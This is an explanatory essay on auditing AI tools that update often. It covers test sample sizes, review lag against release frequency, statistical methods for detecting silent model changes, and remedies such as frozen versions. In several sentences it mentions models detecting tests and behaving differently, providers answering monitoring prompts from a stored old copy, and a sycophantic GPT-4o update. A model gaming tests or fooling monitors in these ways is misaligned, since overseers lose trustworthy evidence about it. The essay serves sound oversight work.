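An inspector who wants 95% confidence looks for the error rate at which the chance of finding no errors in *n* drafts falls to 5%. For a large test, that rate is very close to 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean drafts, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a tool that produces 10 million outputs could still produce 10,000 bad ones. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish between the two.

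A test with a pass mark has a similar uncertainty. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions acceptably, the margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019*

or about two percentage points either way. This matters for China's standard, which requires 90%. A model whose true rate is 89% has roughly a one in six chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions. If its maker can try five times with fresh questions and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 60%. An inspector should therefore record every attempt.

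Both calculations assume that the test questions are a random sample of the inputs the tool will receive in use. Suppose 2% of the site's logs come from a police station that uses an odd format. If the generator gets a fifth of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 0.4%. An inspector who ran 3,000 logs from the other stations without finding an error would report a rate below 0.1%. Testing 30,000 more logs from those other stations would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. GPT-4o's tests had the same weakness, since more questions about maths and coding would not have revealed flattery. Models can also detect some tests and behave differently during them.

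If an inspector runs the generator ten times on each of 300 logs, the repeated runs show how much its output varies on those logs, but little about how it would perform on others. The 3,000 runs therefore can't be counted as 3,000 independent tests.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this steadiness in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four that differed slightly in wording, names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, they calculated how often a model would get all 16 tries right if it answered each question in a group four times.

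The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. On the stricter measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be right, they averaged 85.8%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. If every try had an independent 3% chance of failure, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

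An inspector therefore needs to test several versions of each question and to repeat them. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models did poorly on the same version but rarely failed the other three. A test that used only one of those three would have made the models look almost perfect.

The exam's error rate can't be applied to our news site, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. A generator that reads text logs should do better. But reasoning effort also matters a good deal for text. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from high to low, its strict score on maths and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. An unannounced change to that setting could invalidate a certificate even if the developer hadn't changed the weights.

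### When the next version arrives before the verdict

Let *R* be the number of days a review takes and *U* the number of days between updates. If the maker releases each update at once and the review starts the same day, the live version is unreviewed for the first *R* days of every *U*. The unreviewed share of the time is

*R / U*

If *R* is greater than *U*, the maker replaces every version before its review ends, and users never have a reviewed version.

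OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT's Instant model on 22 January, 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026. The 16 March update was to GPT-5.3 Instant and the 28 May update was to GPT-5.5 Instant, so OpenAI must have introduced the newer model between those dates. That makes at least six changes in 126 days, or one every 25 days on average.

| Length of review | Share of time users have an unreviewed version, with an update every 25 days |
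|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% |
| 1 week | 28% |
| 2 weeks | 56% |
| 25 days or more | 100% |

The last row would include England's six weeks for a major building change, the two months an average filing takes in Beijing and the 85 days the FDA spent on UpDoc. Averages also don't show the busiest periods. From 22 January to 16 March, a two-week review would have left users with an unreviewed version for 41 of the 53 days.

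The largest models change less often. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed 75 days later, on 17 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If a 60-day review had started at launch, GPT-6 Astra would have been without a completed review for 80% of that time.

A maker can avoid this by holding each update back until the review ends. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing. It had found that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cyberattack skills, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A wait like this is easier to justify for a dangerous new model than for a small change of tone. Holding updates back also delays every repair by *R* days. If updates keep arriving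 faster than one inspector can review them, the queue grows until the inspector skips some versions or hires help.

Releasing a new version before its review is finished also has a drawback, because users are exposed to any faults in the meantime. A two-week review of the flattering version of GPT-4o, starting on the day of its release, would have ended more than a week after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

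Researchers have the same difficulty as inspectors. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after that. Google replaced another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, before they could test it.

### App store review

App stores already review frequent updates. Apple checks each new app and each later version before the App Store offers it. The developer submits a finished package, so the reviewer can examine the same code that customers will install. These reviews are usually much quicker than those of a building or medical regulator.

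But most AI apps send the user's question to a model on a server and display the answer. If the news site had a phone app, Apple would review a new version that moved the search button. The site could replace the model that writes all its articles without submitting anything to Apple, because the code on the phone would stay the same. The GPT-4o update and the change to Grok's instructions were both made on the companies' servers.

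An app store can remove an app after complaints or require a filing number before listing it, as Huawei's store does in China. To review the app's model as well, the store would need access to the server and a way to tell when the model had changed.

### Detecting a silent change

An inspector can look for changes from outside by comparing the tool's current answers with a stored sample from the version that passed. A single different answer doesn't show that the tool has changed, because the same version often gives different answers to the same question, so the inspector has to compare many answers statistically.

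Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method of this kind:

1. Collect several answers to each of a set of prompts from both the reference version and the live service.
2. Measure how similar the answers are to others from the same source, and how similar they are to those from the other source.
3. Combine the averages into one number: similarity within the first set, plus similarity within the second, minus twice the similarity between the two. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
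4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times to see how large a result chance alone produces. A real result larger than 95% of the shuffled ones suggests that the models differ.

The test typically detected a difference 77% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers with a different statistical pattern from those produced by Meta's own weights. Some of those differences may have been harmless, since even a hidden watermark changes the pattern.

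*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that this test usually did little better than chance when a provider had only rounded a small model's weights. The test could also raise a false alarm when two companies ran the same model with different software. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the live service. The inspector collects many answers from a trusted copy of the model and checks where the live answer ranks among them. If the models match, high, middling and low ranks should be equally common. Because the inspector needs a copy of the model, this test suits open models better than those a developer keeps private.

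Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues published a much cheaper method in 2025. Some services report the model's probabilities for several candidates for the next word or word fragment. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one fragment in reply, and compared the average probabilities over time. Almost any change to a model shifts these numbers slightly. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the earlier method.

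The researchers monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The method also works only on services that report their probabilities, and 23% of the services the researchers could reach did so.

A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts where a model is almost evenly divided between two opening words. With randomness turned down as far as possible, the model might begin with "Yes" half the time and "The" the other half. A tiny change in the weights can make it always begin with "Yes". The researchers checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.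 Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Checks like these can also catch accidental faults. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

A provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and answer them from a stored copy of the old version, though varying the prompts would make this harder. A filter that affects only stories about violent crime might also not change the answer to "x". And a detector doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so it is best used to decide when a closer inspection is worth paying for.

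### Four ways to handle updates

The most obvious remedy is to freeze the version that passed. The certificate names that version, and the developer keeps it running unchanged. Five of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study document a way for customers to request a fixed version. The hosting company Replicate also labels each version with a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents. An inspector can record the fingerprint and later confirm that the same version is still available, though outsiders have to trust the host to run it.

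A frozen model keeps its faults, and developers eventually retire old versions. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and plans to withdraw it from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months later. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an AI agent whenever its supplier releases a new model version, until the agent has passed its checks again. Under that rule, the news site's generator would be switched off for a share of the time equal to *R/U*, or 12% with an update every 25 days and three days of checks. It would make more sense to suspend the generator only if the supplier forced the site to use the new version.

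A second remedy is to review only the differences between versions. The site could run 3,000 old police logs through both versions and use software to list each draft's claims about each person. If the claims differ in 60 cases, an editor reads those 60 pairs instead of 3,000 new drafts. The site should first run the old version twice, because if those two runs differ in 40 cases, 60 is less alarming. *RADE* (2026) proposes a similar measure for comparing versions, the share of requests on which two versions produce different outcomes, such as answering or passing the request to a person. Reviewing only the differences saves a lot of work, but it misses errors that both versions make.

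The site can also require the comparison before it uses the new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes automatic gates that block an update if it fails agreed tests for safety and performance. Instructions are easier to check than models, because a computer can compare the current text with the approved text, word for word, before every release. Someone should have to explain any edit, even a one-word change that may be harmless.

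The third remedy is to agree on limits in advance and let the maker release any update that stays within them. The FDA's change control plans work this way, and so, more loosely, does the EU's exception for planned changes. The limits have to define which changes count as major, or the maker can call most of its updates minor, as Chinese providers largely can.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest different requirements for three kinds of change. A large change in a model's capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Any change to instructions, filters, data retrieval or routing would require a public log entry within a fixed time. They do not set exact thresholds, and a maker could still learn to keep a model's scores steady on the official questions while the model's behaviour changed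 elsewhere.

Limits on how much worse a tool may get should be measured from the version that originally passed. If each update may be one percentage point worse than the last, fifteen updates could make the tool fifteen points worse without breaking the rule. Strict limits also require a lot of testing. To show that each new model makes serious errors in fewer than 0.1% of drafts, the site would need to check 3,000 drafts every 25 days and find no serious errors. That is about 44,000 drafts a year, more than twice the number of articles it publishes.

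The last remedy is to monitor the live tool continuously. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release, because automated tools had detected that more of its output was triggering content flags. Few outside reviews would have been that quick. But monitoring fails if it measures the wrong thing, as the trial of GPT-4o did by measuring whether users liked the answers. Monitoring also starts only after the tool has reached the public. A maker can reduce the harm by giving a new version to 1% of users first, though a rare error will then take longer to appear.

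The four remedies would probably have worked quite differently in the two cases from 2025.

| Remedy | GPT-4o, April | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Would have protected anyone who could stay on the previous version | Would have worked only if xAI had locked the instructions as well as the model |
| Review of differences | Might have caught it if someone had compared the two versions' answers to emotional questions | A comparison of the instructions would have shown the added lines before release |
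| Limits agreed in advance | Would probably have let it through, since nobody had set a limit on flattery | Would have forbidden the change, but xAI did not know it had made it |
| Continuous monitoring | OpenAI saw the problem within three days | xAI saw the problem the next morning, but switched Grok off only after 16 hours |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors review major releases as they happen, monitor fast-changing parts automatically, and periodically examine what changes slowly, such as a company's management. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true.

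Automatic expiry would be more honest than displaying a certificate for a product that has since changed. It could also be disruptive. If a developer retired a popular model, hundreds of small sites might lose their certificates on the same day. The sites would need plenty of notice and a certifier that had already tested the replacement model.

The cheapest sensible arrangement for our news site is probably to use a fixed version of the model, lock its instructions, and compare drafts from the old and new versions before switching. The site should also keep the software that checks every article against the police log. It should keep the old version of the model available for a few weeks after each change, so that an editor who finds a false accusation on Sunday night can switch back without asking anyone.
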